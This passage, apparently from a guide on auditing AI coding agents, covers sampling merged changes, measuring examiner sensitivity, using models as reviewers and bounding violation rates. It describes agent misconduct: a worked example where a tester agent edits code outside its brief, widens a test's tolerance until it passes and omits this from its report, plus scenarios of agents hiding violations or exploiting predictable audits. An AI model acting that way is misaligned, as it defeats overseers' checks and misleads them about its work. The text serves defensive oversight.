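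The 0.56% estimate depends heavily on the 30 clean changes from the larger group. Each of them represents almost 37 changes, while each audited high-risk change represents 3.3. One violation in the larger group would have raised the estimate to 3.6%. Because the team audited a larger share of the high-risk changes, it has weaker evidence about the rest, where thirty audits are only enough to detect a violation rate of about 10%.

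If a few changes are too important for the team to risk missing, auditors should examine them all. The PCAOB treats such items as separate from the sample. The invented organisation might examine all ten changes to its payment code and draw the other 50 audits from the remaining 1,190.

Risk-weighted selection gives each change its own selection probability instead of assigning it to a group. A change to a build file might have a 30% chance of selection, and an ordinary documentation edit 2%. To estimate the total number of violations, the auditors divide 1 by the selection probability of each change in which they found a violation, then add up the results. A violation in the build file would count as 3.3 violations, and one in the documentation edit as 50. Every change should have a probability above zero, but very small probabilities make the estimate unstable because a single finding can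 dominate it.

#### Why auditing only risky changes says nothing about the rest

A team might use all 60 audits on the 100 high-risk changes. The IPPC standard accepts targeted sampling if the only purpose is to find pests, but it rules out any probability statement about the whole shipment. The same applies here. After 60 clean audits in the high-risk group, the violation rate among the other 1,100 changes could still be 0% or 20%, because nobody audited them.

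The team could also be wrong about which changes are risky, and an audit that covers only the changes they suspect would never reveal the mistake. If auditors looked only at build files, they would find violations only there, and each finding would seem to confirm that they were looking in the right place. Auditing even a few of the other merged changes can correct this.

Evidence on predicting bad changes supports choosing part of the audit sample at random. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 4.5% of agents' merges had a verified follow-up fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for people's merges. Overall, signals available at the time of the merge differed only slightly between changes that needed a fix and those that didn't. The study cites a model by Rahman and Shihab (2026) that predicts later modifications from the changed code with an AUC of 0.671. Given one change that developers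 later modified and one that they left alone, the model ranks the first as riskier about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Size is a more promising basis for groups. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) counted the code-quality problems introduced by each of 1,210 merged bug fixes from five agents. The differences between agents largely disappeared after the study adjusted for the number of changed lines, so larger changes were the main reason for higher counts. However, both studies measured faults in code, and even a one-line change can contain a role violation. For role violations, it makes more sense to group changes by what the agent could have done, such as whether it edited existing tests or had access to a live system, and then perhaps by size.

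### Changes that fail together

Violations by agents often have a common cause. For example, the six exceptions that Manji found in Bashi AI's enforced period all came from one stack of pull requests, which suggests one bad decision rather than six. Changes from the same session share a brief and a conversation, and changes made under the same prompt version or model share that prompt's or model's weaknesses.

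This matters if auditors select whole sessions. Doing so is tempting because they can read one brief and one log and then examine 20 changes. But 60 changes from three sessions carry less information than 60 from different sessions. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of audited changes per session, and ρ measures how alike changes from one session are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than changes from different sessions, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With 20 changes per session and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 60 audits are worth about 60 / 2.9 = 21 independent ones. As a rough guide, that many could reliably detect only a violation rate of 13% or more. If ρ were 1, the 60 audits would be worth only three independent ones.

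Nobody knows ρ before the first few audits. Inspectors have the same difficulty with pests that cluster in some boxes of a shipment. The IPPC standard gives a formula that allows for clustering, but according to the standard, inspectors generally don't know how strong it is. The standard also describes the expected effect on the required sample size as small in most cases, but that judgement is about pests, and agents that share a faulty prompt may be much more alike.

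The simplest solution is to draw individual changes at random from the whole list. The probabilities in the first table then hold for that list however clustered its violations are, because every set of 60 changes is equally likely to be drawn. The auditors have to read more briefs, but they rarely audit several changes from the same session. They can also group the changes by session and limit how many they take from each, as long as they weight the results.

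Random selection doesn't stop clustering from affecting predictions about later months. If every agent used the same model and prompt in October, October's 1,200 changes are in some ways a single trial of that combination. A clean sample is good evidence about October, but little evidence about November if the team changes the prompt on November 1.

### When to draw the sample

If the auditors draw all 60 changes at the end of a 30-day month, a violation goes undetected for about 15 days on average before it can be selected. If they draw about 14 changes every week instead, the average falls to 3.5 days. The number of audits is the same, and in both cases the time spent examining the changes adds to the exposure time.

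Drawing the sample weekly doesn't catch more violations, since each change still has a 5% chance of selection. It shortens exposure only for the few violations that the audit catches. It can also let auditors get session files before an agent product deletes them, and let the team correct a faulty brief before it affects another three weeks of work. However, weekly draws add some administration and may tempt the team to read too much into one week. An audit of 14 changes would reliably find a violation only if about 19% or more of all changes had one, so the team should judge the month's sample as a whole.

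The number of merges varies from week to week. If the auditors always draw 14, a change has a 3.5% chance of selection in a week with 400 merges and a 7% chance in a week with 200. They can avoid weighting the results by setting the monthly total with the formula and then drawing the same percentage of merges each week.

#### Keeping the draw unpredictable

If the selection is predictable, an agent that can read the audit script, or a person who directs agents, might keep questionable work out of the sample. A rule such as "every twentieth pull request" or "everything merged on the first Monday" makes this easy. The auditors should save the final list of merged changes before generating the random seed, the starting number from which a program makes its selection. Someone else can then use the list, seed and program to repeat the draw and confirm that nobody replaced an inconvenient change.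 The agents should not have access to the seed or the selected changes until the audit is over.

The team must also accept the sample it gets. The IPPC standard says it is unacceptable to repeat a correctly executed sampling in the hope of a different result. If an auditor draws three samples and reports only the one with the fewest violations, the stated confidence level no longer holds.

#### An extra draw after a change of model or prompt

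A new model, agent product or standing prompt can suddenly change the violation rate. The organisation merges about 40 changes a day, so if it switched models the day after a monthly draw, roughly 1,200 changes would merge before the next draw. Instead of waiting, it could audit 29 changes from the first three days after the switch, enough to detect a violation rate of 10%. At the illustrative $50 per audit, this would cost $1,450.

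These extra audits need to be a separate group in the monthly estimate. If 120 changes merged in those three days, each of the 29 audits would represent about four changes, while each of the month's 60 other audits would represent 18.

A US engine-testing rule in the eCFR takes a similar approach. Manufacturers of engine families with larger production volumes divide a long production year into as many as four test periods and pick an engine at random early in each one. For newly certified engines, they pick one more in the first period, when they have the least experience with the design.

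### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The methods above fix the number of audits in advance. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a plan for production lines in which the amount of inspection depends on what the inspector finds. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a later Bell Labs paper, sets out its rules:

1. Inspect every item until a chosen number *i* in a row are free of defects.
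2. Then inspect only a fraction *f* of the items.
3. When an inspected item is defective, return to inspecting every item.

*On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (Mikami, 1956) describes a plan that aims to keep the percentage of defective items in the accepted product below a set figure. The plan suits only inspections that leave the item intact, as auditing code does.

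Suppose the invented organisation sets *i* at 59 and keeps *f* at 5%. If violations occur independently at a constant rate *p*, the long-run share of changes that examiners inspect is:

f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

The expression (1 − p)^i is the chance that the next 59 changes are all clean. It is close to 1 when violations are rare, so examiners inspect little more than 5% of changes. When violations are common, long clean runs hardly ever occur, and examiners inspect almost every change. The last column of this table assumes that examiners notice and repair every violation in the changes they inspect.

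| Violation rate before inspection | Share inspected | Changes inspected a month | Violation rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.7% | 104 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 14.8% | 177 | 1.7% |
| 5% | 52% | 625 | 2.4% |
| 10% | 96% | 1,156 | 0.4% |

The violation rate after repair is highest, at about 2.5%, when agents break their roles in roughly 4% of changes. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit. An ordinary 5% sample gives no such limit. If agents broke their roles in 10% of changes, repairing the violations in the sample would leave the rate at 9.5%.

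This rule can create more work than the examiners can handle. At a violation rate of 5%, they would have to inspect about 390 changes on average to get 59 clean ones in a row, which is about ten days of the organisation's merges. A team staffed for 60 audits a month can't suddenly inspect 40 changes a day. It could apply the rule separately to each role, so that a violation by the tester triggers full inspection only of the tester's changes, or it could pause the agent that committed the violation until the examiners catch up.

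Dodge's inspectors also caught defects before the product left the factory, while an after-merge audit finds violations that may already have done harm. The plan therefore works better for reviewing changes before they merge. Reviewers would read every change from a new agent, move to a sample after a long enough run without violations, and return to reading every change when they find a violation.

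The plan's guarantee depends on statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant probability of a defect, with each item's condition independent of the others. Agents' violations don't meet that definition if they cluster by session or if their rate jumps with a new model. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without statistical control the plan still guarantees a limit, but a different one.

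The protection could be much weaker in an extreme case. Suppose agents kept to their roles whenever examiners inspected everything and broke them in every change once sampling began. With one change in 20 sampled at random, an average of 19 violations would get through before an examiner picked one. Each cycle would then average 59 clean changes and 20 violations, so 19 of every 79 changes, or 24%, would contain an undiscovered violation. A milder version of this pattern could arise without the agents intending it, if a team tightened its briefs during full inspection and relaxed them afterwards. Agents should therefore have no way to learn which phase the plan is in, and their briefs should be the same in both.

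### How financial auditors choose their samples

When financial auditors test whether a company's staff followed a control, such as approving each payment, they first set a tolerable rate, the highest rate of departures they would accept without relying on the control less. In an example in the PCAOB's standard, the tolerable rate is 5%. If the auditor finds no departures in 60 items, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% is acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, the risk may be unacceptably high. The standard leaves the case of one departure to the auditor's judgement.

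The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, publishes tables for such decisions in its guide to audit sampling. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reprints one of them, in which finding one departure in 60 items gives an upper limit of 7.7% on the departure rate. To allow for one departure and still support a limit of 5%, an auditor has to plan for a sample of about 93 items.

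Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, asked six large accounting firms how they choose samples for testing controls. The firms typically planned for no departures, mostly with 90% to 95% confidence and tolerable rates of 5% to 10%. Those settings produce samples of 22 items (at 90% confidence and a 10% tolerable rate) to 59 items (at 95% and 5%). A control that operates thousands of times a year doesn't need many more, for the reason given earlier about long lists. The US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG, 2011) specifies similar settings, with confidence of 90%, 95% or 99%, a tolerable rate of 5% to 10%, and no expected exceptions.

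Some of the firms' habits are poor models for a software team. Five of the six allowed haphazard selection when testing controls, and only one of those five mentioned requiring a larger sample to compensate. Christensen and colleagues point out that spreadsheet software makes it easy to draw a random sample. A team that already has its merged changes in a file has even less reason to choose them by hand.

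Two firms said that auditors who find a departure can double the sample and accept the control if the additional items are all clean. This raises the risk of accepting a bad control. If the true departure rate is 5%, an auditor who examines 59 items and accepts the control only when all are clean will accept it 4.8% of the time. If the auditor may also examine another 59 items after finding a single departure, this rises to 5.6%. The increase is small because only one extension is allowed. If the auditor kept extending the sample until the results looked good, the error rate would be unknown, so the team should write down any rule for extensions before it starts. Another firm said it typically doesn't expand the sample because further testing would probably find more departures.

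PCAOB's standard is stricter about missing evidence. If auditors can't examine a selected item or find a suitable alternative test, they should ordinarily count it as a departure. A software team should do the same when a sampled change lacks the session log needed to check a rule. Replacing it with a change that has a log would make the record look better than it is.

The standard also says that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties or that otherwise leave no documentary evidence. To learn whether the tester has permission to merge, the team should inspect the account's permissions, since 60 ordinary changes could all be clean even if the tester had that permission. But a sample of change records can help show whether the tester stayed within its role in particular changes.

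Financial auditors designed these methods to support an opinion on a company's accounts, and the PCAOB standard has applied to audits since 1983. A tolerable rate of 5% or even 10% can be reasonable for that purpose because departures from a control usually outnumber the errors they cause in the accounts. For example, a payment without a recorded approval may still be correct. Auditors also test account balances directly, and can do more of this testing if a control turns out to be weak.

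A software team may have nothing comparable. In the invented organisation, a violation rate of 5% would mean 60 violations a month. These would cost $12,000 if they were all stray edits to internal documentation, with the illustrative harm of $200 each, but $3 million if they were all changed build permissions at $50,000 each. The audit would use the same sample of 60 changes in both cases, with the same chance of including a violation. The team should therefore base its tolerable rate on the harm that one violation can do, and put a gate on any class whose resulting sample would be too large to examine.

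## Examining a sampled change and measuring what examiners miss

Sampling 60 changes a month helps the invented organisation only if its examiners recognise the violations in them. The running example assumes they notice 60% of the violations. A team has to measure this sensitivity on its own examiners, because published rates for finding problems in code range from 3% to 98%, depending on the problem, the instructions and the examiner.

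### Reading the brief before the diff

For each change, the examiner needs the agent's role, the brief, the diff and description, the platform's event record and the session log. A sensible order of work is:

1. Read the role and the brief, and write down which files and actions the task should need.
2. Mark which of the role's rules apply.
3. Read the diff and test each of those rules against it, allowing only the exceptions in the brief.
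4. Compare the description with the diff, looking for edits it omits and claims the diff doesn't support.
5. Search the session log for anything the diff and the event record can't show.
6. Record a verdict on every rule, with the evidence.

The examiner reads the brief first because a useful edit is easy to accept as part of the task once they have seen it. An examiner who has already written "one new file under `tests/`" will question a second file.

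The verdict on each rule is "kept", "broken", "not applicable" or "cannot tell". "Cannot tell" covers cases such as a missing log. The audit should ordinarily count these cases as departures, as financial auditors do. The evidence for each verdict should include the identifier of the merged revision, the rule's wording at the time, and the line or log entry that decided it. Another person should be able to check the verdict from this evidence alone.

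A poor description slows the fourth step. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about agents' pull requests. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project, validation beyond the automated tests, and an identifiable owner after the merge. When these are missing, reviewers take on extra work, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". A reviewer can send such a change back, but an auditor has to work out the reasons for it when it is already in use.

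Examiners don't need to know which developer directed the agent. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), a study of code review, reports in its full title that a code author's seniority biased reviewers but disclosing AI use did not. The study tested the second result on several sets of code. A full check can confirm beforehand that the right person approved the change, so the team can remove people's names from the examiner's copy.

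### A change whose tests pass

Suppose the tester's brief is "Add tests for the rounding of invoice totals", with no exceptions. The agent's pull request passes every test. Its description reads "Adds four tests for invoice rounding. All tests pass." The diff contains a new test file, a one-line correction to `billing/rounding.py`, and an edit that raises the error allowed by an existing discount test from one cent to one dollar.

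| Rule | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Permitted paths | Broken | The diff changes `billing/rounding.py`, which the brief does not name |
| 2. Permitted edits | Broken | The discount test accepts a larger error, and the brief does not mention that test |
| 3. Permitted actions on the platform | Kept | The event record shows that the tester only opened the pull request |
| 4. Permitted reads and commands | Kept | The session log shows commands only in the test container and no credential files |
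| 5. Required approval | Kept | A person from the billing team approved the final revision |
| 6. Required disclosure | Broken | The description omits the altered discount test |

The log also shows how this happened. One of the new tests failed because the billing code had a rounding error. The agent fixed the error, which made the discount test fail, and then widened that test's accepted range until it passed. Each step helped to finish the task, but discounts can now be wrong by up to a dollar without any test failing.

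The billing team's approval doesn't excuse the edits, because an exception is valid only if it was in the brief. The change counts once towards the overall violation rate and once towards the rate for each of the three broken rules.

### How often people miss problems in code

The older evidence comes from *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013), which studied manual reviews of web applications with SQL injection flaws. These flaws let an attacker insert commands into a database query. Later researchers describe the reviews as relatively ineffective.

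In one of those later studies, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021), 146 participants reviewed a Java change of about 140 lines with one of two planted flaws, both caused by failing to check a user's input. Of the 80 participants who received an SQL injection flaw, a textbook example, 52 found it (65%). Only 14 of the other 66 (21%) noticed that the code accepted a negative amount, a flaw with no familiar pattern. The researchers then told those who had missed their flaw that the code contained a vulnerability. Another 20 found it on a second reading, but 60 still did not.

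Reviewers find more security flaws when they are told to look for them. In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two flaws in a change and divided 150 participants into four groups. Among those given no special instructions, 3% found the flaw that exposed sensitive information and 21% found the outdated encryption method. Among those told to look for security problems, the figures were 46% and 61%. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve these results, even when the researchers cut it to seven items relevant to the change.

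An examiner who reads a sampled change as an ordinary code review will therefore probably miss many role violations, so the team should tell the examiner that the purpose is to find them. The examiner still needs the written rules, despite the result for checklists, because developers already have some idea of what a security flaw is but can't know an agent's permitted folders without reading its role.

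Examiners' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring what they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. Participants could read, run and edit the code before handing it over. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

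In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the compulsory check, but in 23 of these the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made a billing function ignore refunds. Rerunning the example could not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund could, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

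Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into the repair, so making examiners spend longer wouldn't necessarily raise their sensitivity. Still, a five-minute audit of a complicated change deserves a second look. The rate also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so 39% is a poor guide to any particular defect.

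All four studies measured defects in code, not role violations. An edit in a forbidden folder may be easier to find than a defect because the file path reveals it, while a helpful edit that exceeds the brief may be harder to find because the code looks fine. The human check of Qu and colleagues' automatic judge, mentioned earlier, did concern unauthorised actions, but it tested the judge's verdicts rather than a person's ability to find such violations in a merged pull request.

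### Models as examiners

A model can read far more changes than a person, but it misses many problems. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests. After stricter tests and a recheck of the labels, 55 counted as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings and could read the code and run its own tests.

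| Model | Wrong patches caught at low effort | Wrong patches caught at high effort | Average cost per review, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 33% | 55% | 8.6 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 51% | 3.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 49% | 0.5 cents |

Across all settings, the models rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews (41%) and correct patches in 27 of 315 (9%). Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes a review tool, conclude that no setting is a strong gate. They warn that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Some apparent misses may therefore have been reasonable verdicts.

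At 8.6 cents a review, a model could review all 1,200 of the invented organisation's monthly changes for about $100. A false-alarm rate of 9% would produce roughly 100 false alarms. Having a person check each one in an ordinary $50 audit would cost about $5,000, more than the $3,000 monthly audit of 60 changes. Model reviews would cost more if they also covered session logs.

Models differ widely in how they balance missed defects against false alarms. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026), eight models reviewed planted defects in scientific code along with 69 clean changes. Each model caught 31 to 46 of the 47 defects that reached the review and wrongly rejected 0 to 40 of the clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects but also rejected the most clean changes, so a high catch rate is weak evidence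 of a good reviewer unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports systematic overcorrection when models judge whether code meets its requirements. That task is close to checking a role's rules, so the same overcorrection would cause false alarms in an audit. The way the team asks the question can also matter. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that models choosing between two pieces of code were strongly sensitive to the order of the options, so it is safer to ask a model for a verdict and evidence on one rule at a time.

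Field data on review agents provide less evidence of their accuracy. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,109 pull requests. Among those that received comments but no formal decision, 45.20% merged when only review agents had commented, compared with 68.37% when only people had. The study also calculated a signal ratio, the share of an agent's comments that concerned serious or important problems. Of 98 abandoned pull requests with comments only from agents, 60.2% had a ratio of 30% or less, and 12 of the 13 agents averaged below 60%.

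This suggests people would have to sort through many minor comments to find the important ones. The ratio doesn't measure the agents' sensitivity, because nobody knew how many problems the code contained. It also relied partly on keywords, and Chowdhury and colleagues calculated it only for abandoned pull requests, so it can't show that noisy comments caused the lower merge rate.

#### Datadog's classifier of malicious changes

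The monitoring company Datadog has published the most encouraging figures, all of them its own. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, describe a model that reads each of the company's nearly 10,000 weekly pull requests and classifies it as benign or malicious. They report accuracy above 99.3%, a false-positive rate of 0.03% and balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of benign changes passed. If all three figures describe the same data, the classifier caught at least 87% of the malicious changes:

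2 × 0.935 − 0.9997 = 0.870

That condition may not hold. The test set contained hundreds of pull requests, too few to measure a rate of 3 in 10,000, so the false-positive figure may come from live use. The plain accuracy figure is not very informative, because a classifier that passed everything would also score highly if nearly all changes were benign.

The classifier's history is more useful to an audit team than its headline figures. An early version had a false-positive rate above 10%, which would have meant about 1,000 false alarms a week. Over six months, the team labelled examples by hand, added known false alarms to the instructions and had people judge every alert. The team also split large diffs into pieces, because accuracy fell when the model read them whole. An audit for role violations would have to split diffs carefully, since the brief and the forbidden edit might end up in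 different pieces.

Malicious code often contains recognisable signs, such as a disguised command, that a well-meant role violation lacks. Fast detection can also come too late. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that on 27 February 2026 the classifier alerted Datadog 33 seconds after an attacking AI agent had opened a pull request. By then, the automated test system had already tried and failed to run the attacker's command. The agent's second pull request, 18 minutes later, ran a command within 15 seconds. Restrictions on permissions and branches kept the attacker from changing the main code.

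### When the examiner and the author are the same model

A model examining a change written by another session of itself may favour its own kind of code, but the evidence for this is weaker than often assumed. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, but Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, also chose Claude's about 64% of the time. Much of the difference came from Claude's preference for documented code. After the researchers standardised the solutions' style, no model showed a significant preference for its own.

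*Bias in the Loop* (2026) also identifies similar style as one way a shared model family can lead to favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that early studies confused self-preference with quality. A model may be right to prefer its own answers if they are better.

These studies are mostly about choosing between solutions, but in an audit the examiner can share the author's mistake without preferring the author's code. Suppose a brief says "clean up the invoice tests", and the model interprets this as permission to delete slow ones. A second session of the model with the same brief may well interpret it the same way and record no violation. Removing the style of the code wouldn't help, because the error comes from how the model interprets the brief.

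The team can test for this by giving the same known violations to the author's model, a model from another company and a person, then comparing what each misses. If the author's model misses many that the others catch, it shouldn't be the only examiner. The test should include violations that the author's model committed in real work, because invented ones may not expose its particular weaknesses. Until the team has these results, a model from another company is a sensible default, although it may still share some errors with the author's model. If an agent deliberately hides its violations, examiners could miss them more often than they miss the ordinary violations in a test.

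### Planting known violations in the audit queue

To measure sensitivity, a team needs changes whose violations it already knows about. The organiser of the test, who doesn't examine any changes, can prepare them as follows:

1. Copy some merged changes that two people have judged clean into a separate repository.
2. Add one violation to each copy, and adjust the description and session log to match.
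3. Mix the copies into the audit queue, along with some unaltered clean copies.
4. Count a violation as found only if the examiner identifies it, not if the examiner flags the change for another reason.
5. Remove all the copies from the results before estimating the violation rate.

Planted violations must stay out of the live branch, because a loosened test there could let a real fault reach users, and other agents might build on it. The copies that contain them also need to look ordinary. If they all lack a session log or carry the same date, examiners will learn to spot the copies instead of the violations.

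If the examiners find 12 of 20 planted violations, their estimated sensitivity is 0.6, with an exact binomial 95% interval of about 0.36 to 0.81. If they find 60 of 100, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.70.

Missed violations increase the number of changes the team has to audit. The earlier sample-size formula assumed perfect examiners. With imperfect ones, an audited change produces a finding with probability *p* × *s*, so the formula becomes:

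n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × s)

For a violation rate of 1% on a long list, the results are:

| Sensitivity | Changes to audit |
|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 299 |
| 0.81 | 369 |
| 0.6 | 498 |
| 0.36 | 831 |

The extra 199 audits needed at a sensitivity of 0.6 would cost $9,950 at the illustrative $50 each. The invented organisation would need more than eight months to complete 498 audits, compared with five months for 299. Its ordinary monthly sample would also be less likely to reveal a violation. With a violation rate of 5%, the sample has a 96% chance of including a violation, but examiners have only about an 84% chance of finding one.

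The mix of planted violations can distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose ten of the 20 are edits in forbidden folders, of which examiners find nine, and ten are subtly loosened tests, of which they find three. The average is still 0.6. If a full check already catches edits in forbidden folders, the violations left for examiners to find are more like the loosened tests, where their sensitivity is 0.3 and the team would need 998 audits. The team should report each class separately and plant mostly violations that take judgement to recognise.

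Variety within a class also matters. Twenty copies of one loosened test reveal little more than one copy, because an examiner who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) had a similar problem. It scored 72 reviews of eight cases with planted defects, and according to its full title, correcting for clusters "killed" its result.

A small test can take little human time. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a reviewer took about an hour to check 12 pairs of changes, each with a clean and a defective version. The AI auditors then found 10 of the 12 defects (95% interval: 55% to 95%). They also accepted all 12 clean versions, but the interval for that result was 76% to 100%, so their false-alarm rate could still be 20%.

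Planting a few violations every month is better than running a single large test, because examiners may read more carefully during an announced test and then relax. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of this: participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants also fixed more silent defects after seeing their first-round results (51%, up from 28%), although practice may explain some of the gain. Showing examiners what they missed is worth trying if the team uses new violations the next month.

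### Correcting for false alarms

Examiners also flag clean changes, for example because they overlook an exception in the brief. If *e* is the share of clean changes they wrongly flag, the share of all audited changes they flag is:

flagged share = p × s + (1 − p) × e

The first part comes from real violations and the second from false alarms. Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

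p = (flagged share − e) / (s − e)

Suppose examiners flag 3 of 60 changes, or 5%. Their sensitivity is 0.6, and they wrongly flagged 1 of 50 clean copies, so *e* is 2%. The estimated violation rate is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.6 − 0.02) = 5.2%. This is close to the uncorrected 5% only because missed violations and false alarms nearly cancel out. Correcting for the misses alone would give 8.3%.

The denominator, *s* − *e*, is Youden's J, which Shen and colleagues use to compare model reviewers. When it is near zero, examiners flag clean changes almost as often as violations, and the correction becomes useless. The correction can also produce a negative rate. If examiners had flagged only one change in 60, the formula would give −0.6%, which the team should report as zero.

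The correction is unreliable when samples are small. One false alarm in 50 is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 10.6%. The estimated violation rate would be 8.3% at the low end of that range, but at the high end false alarms could account for all three flags.

For a small audit, it is usually better to have a second person check every flagged change against the rule, the brief and the recorded evidence. This takes little time when flags are few, and it removes most false alarms. The team can then divide the share of confirmed violations by *s*. Because the second person may dismiss some real violations, the planted ones have to go through the same check and count as found only if that person confirms them.

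### Using two independent examiners

A second examiner can also read every sampled change, including those the first considered clean. If each notices 60% of violations and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%. The sample needed to detect a 1% violation rate falls from 498 to 356 changes. But reading each of those changes twice takes 712 readings, so a team that only wants to find a violation would do better to have one person read 498.

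In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because examiners tend to miss the same difficult cases. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that one AI review found 57% of the defects in five of its author's own artefacts, while a panel of three found 84%. Three independent reviews, each finding 57%, would together have found about 92%. The shortfall is consistent with the reviews missing some of the same defects, though five artefacts are too few to confirm this.

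Double reading is most useful for high-risk changes, where finding each violation matters more than estimating a rate, and for checking the examiners. Both examiners must record their verdicts before seeing each other's. Suppose that over six months the first examiner finds six real violations and the second finds five, with three on both lists. The first found three of the second's five, which suggests that the first examiner's sensitivity is 60%. The estimated total is 6 × 5 / 3 = 10 violations. The two lists together contain eight, so both examiners probably missed about two.

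This method needs no planted violations, but it assumes that the examiners' misses are unrelated. If both examiners overlook the same kind of loosened test, the method will overestimate their sensitivity. Planted violations can expose that error, because the organiser knows about them even when both examiners miss them. So a team can have two people read perhaps ten of the 60 sampled changes each month and keep planting violations in the queue for both.

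## Interpreting the audit result and responding to violations

Suppose the invented organisation's examiners finish a month's 60 audits and confirm no violations. The violation rate was then probably below about 8%. As many as 97 of the 1,200 merged changes could still contain a violation, so a manager could not conclude from the audits that the agents kept to their roles.

### What a clean audit proves

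Assume for a moment that examiners notice everything. The earlier sample-size formula then works in reverse. The upper bound is the violation rate at which the chance of drawing 60 clean changes falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.0487

That is 4.9%, or about 58 of the 1,200 changes. At any higher rate, fewer than one random sample in twenty would have come out clean. (Allowing for the list's limited length lowers the 58 by about two.)

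A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the upper bound after *n* clean audits is about 3/*n*. For 60 audits this is 5%. The shortcut is less accurate for small samples. After 10 clean audits it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

Examiners miss some violations, so the 4.9% is a bound on *p* × *s*, and the team has to divide it by the sensitivity *s* to get a bound on *p*. With *s* = 0.6, the bound on *p* rises to 8.1%, or 97 changes.

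If the examiners confirm one violation, the bound is the rate at which the chance of finding none or one falls to 5%. The same method works for two:

| Confirmed violations in 60 audits | Upper bound with perfect examiners | Upper bound with *s* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% (58 changes) | 8.1% (97 changes) |
| 1 | 7.7% (92 changes) | 12.8% (153 changes) |
| 2 | 10.1% (121 changes) | 16.9% (202 changes) |

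The last column treats the sensitivity as known. If the team estimated it from only 20 planted violations, the true sensitivity could plausibly be between 0.36 and 0.81, so the bound after a clean audit could be between 6.0% and 13.5%.

Clean audits are common even when violations are not rare. With *s* = 0.6 and 12 violations among the month's 1,200 changes, the audit finds nothing 70% of the time. An organisation with that many violations every month would see about eight clean audits a year. With 24 violations, the audit still finds nothing 48% of the time.

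The bound is also weaker for any single rule. If only 10 of the 60 sampled changes edited an existing test, agents could have broken the rule against loosening tests in only those 10. The bound on how often agents break this rule when they edit an existing test is then 26% with perfect examiners and 43% with *s* = 0.6.

If the agents' model and prompt stayed the same, combining audits from several months narrows the range. Three clean months make 180 audits, which lowers the bound to 2.8% with *s* = 0.6.

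A report of the result should therefore include the population, the number of audits, the rules tested, the sensitivity and the bound. It could read, "We audited 60 of 1,200 merged changes, chosen at random, and confirmed no violations of rules 1 to 6. If examiners notice 60% of violations, fewer than 8.1% of the changes contained one, at 95% confidence."

### Responding to a violation

Suppose the audit finds the pull request described earlier, in which the tester corrected the billing code and loosened a discount test's tolerance from one cent to one dollar.

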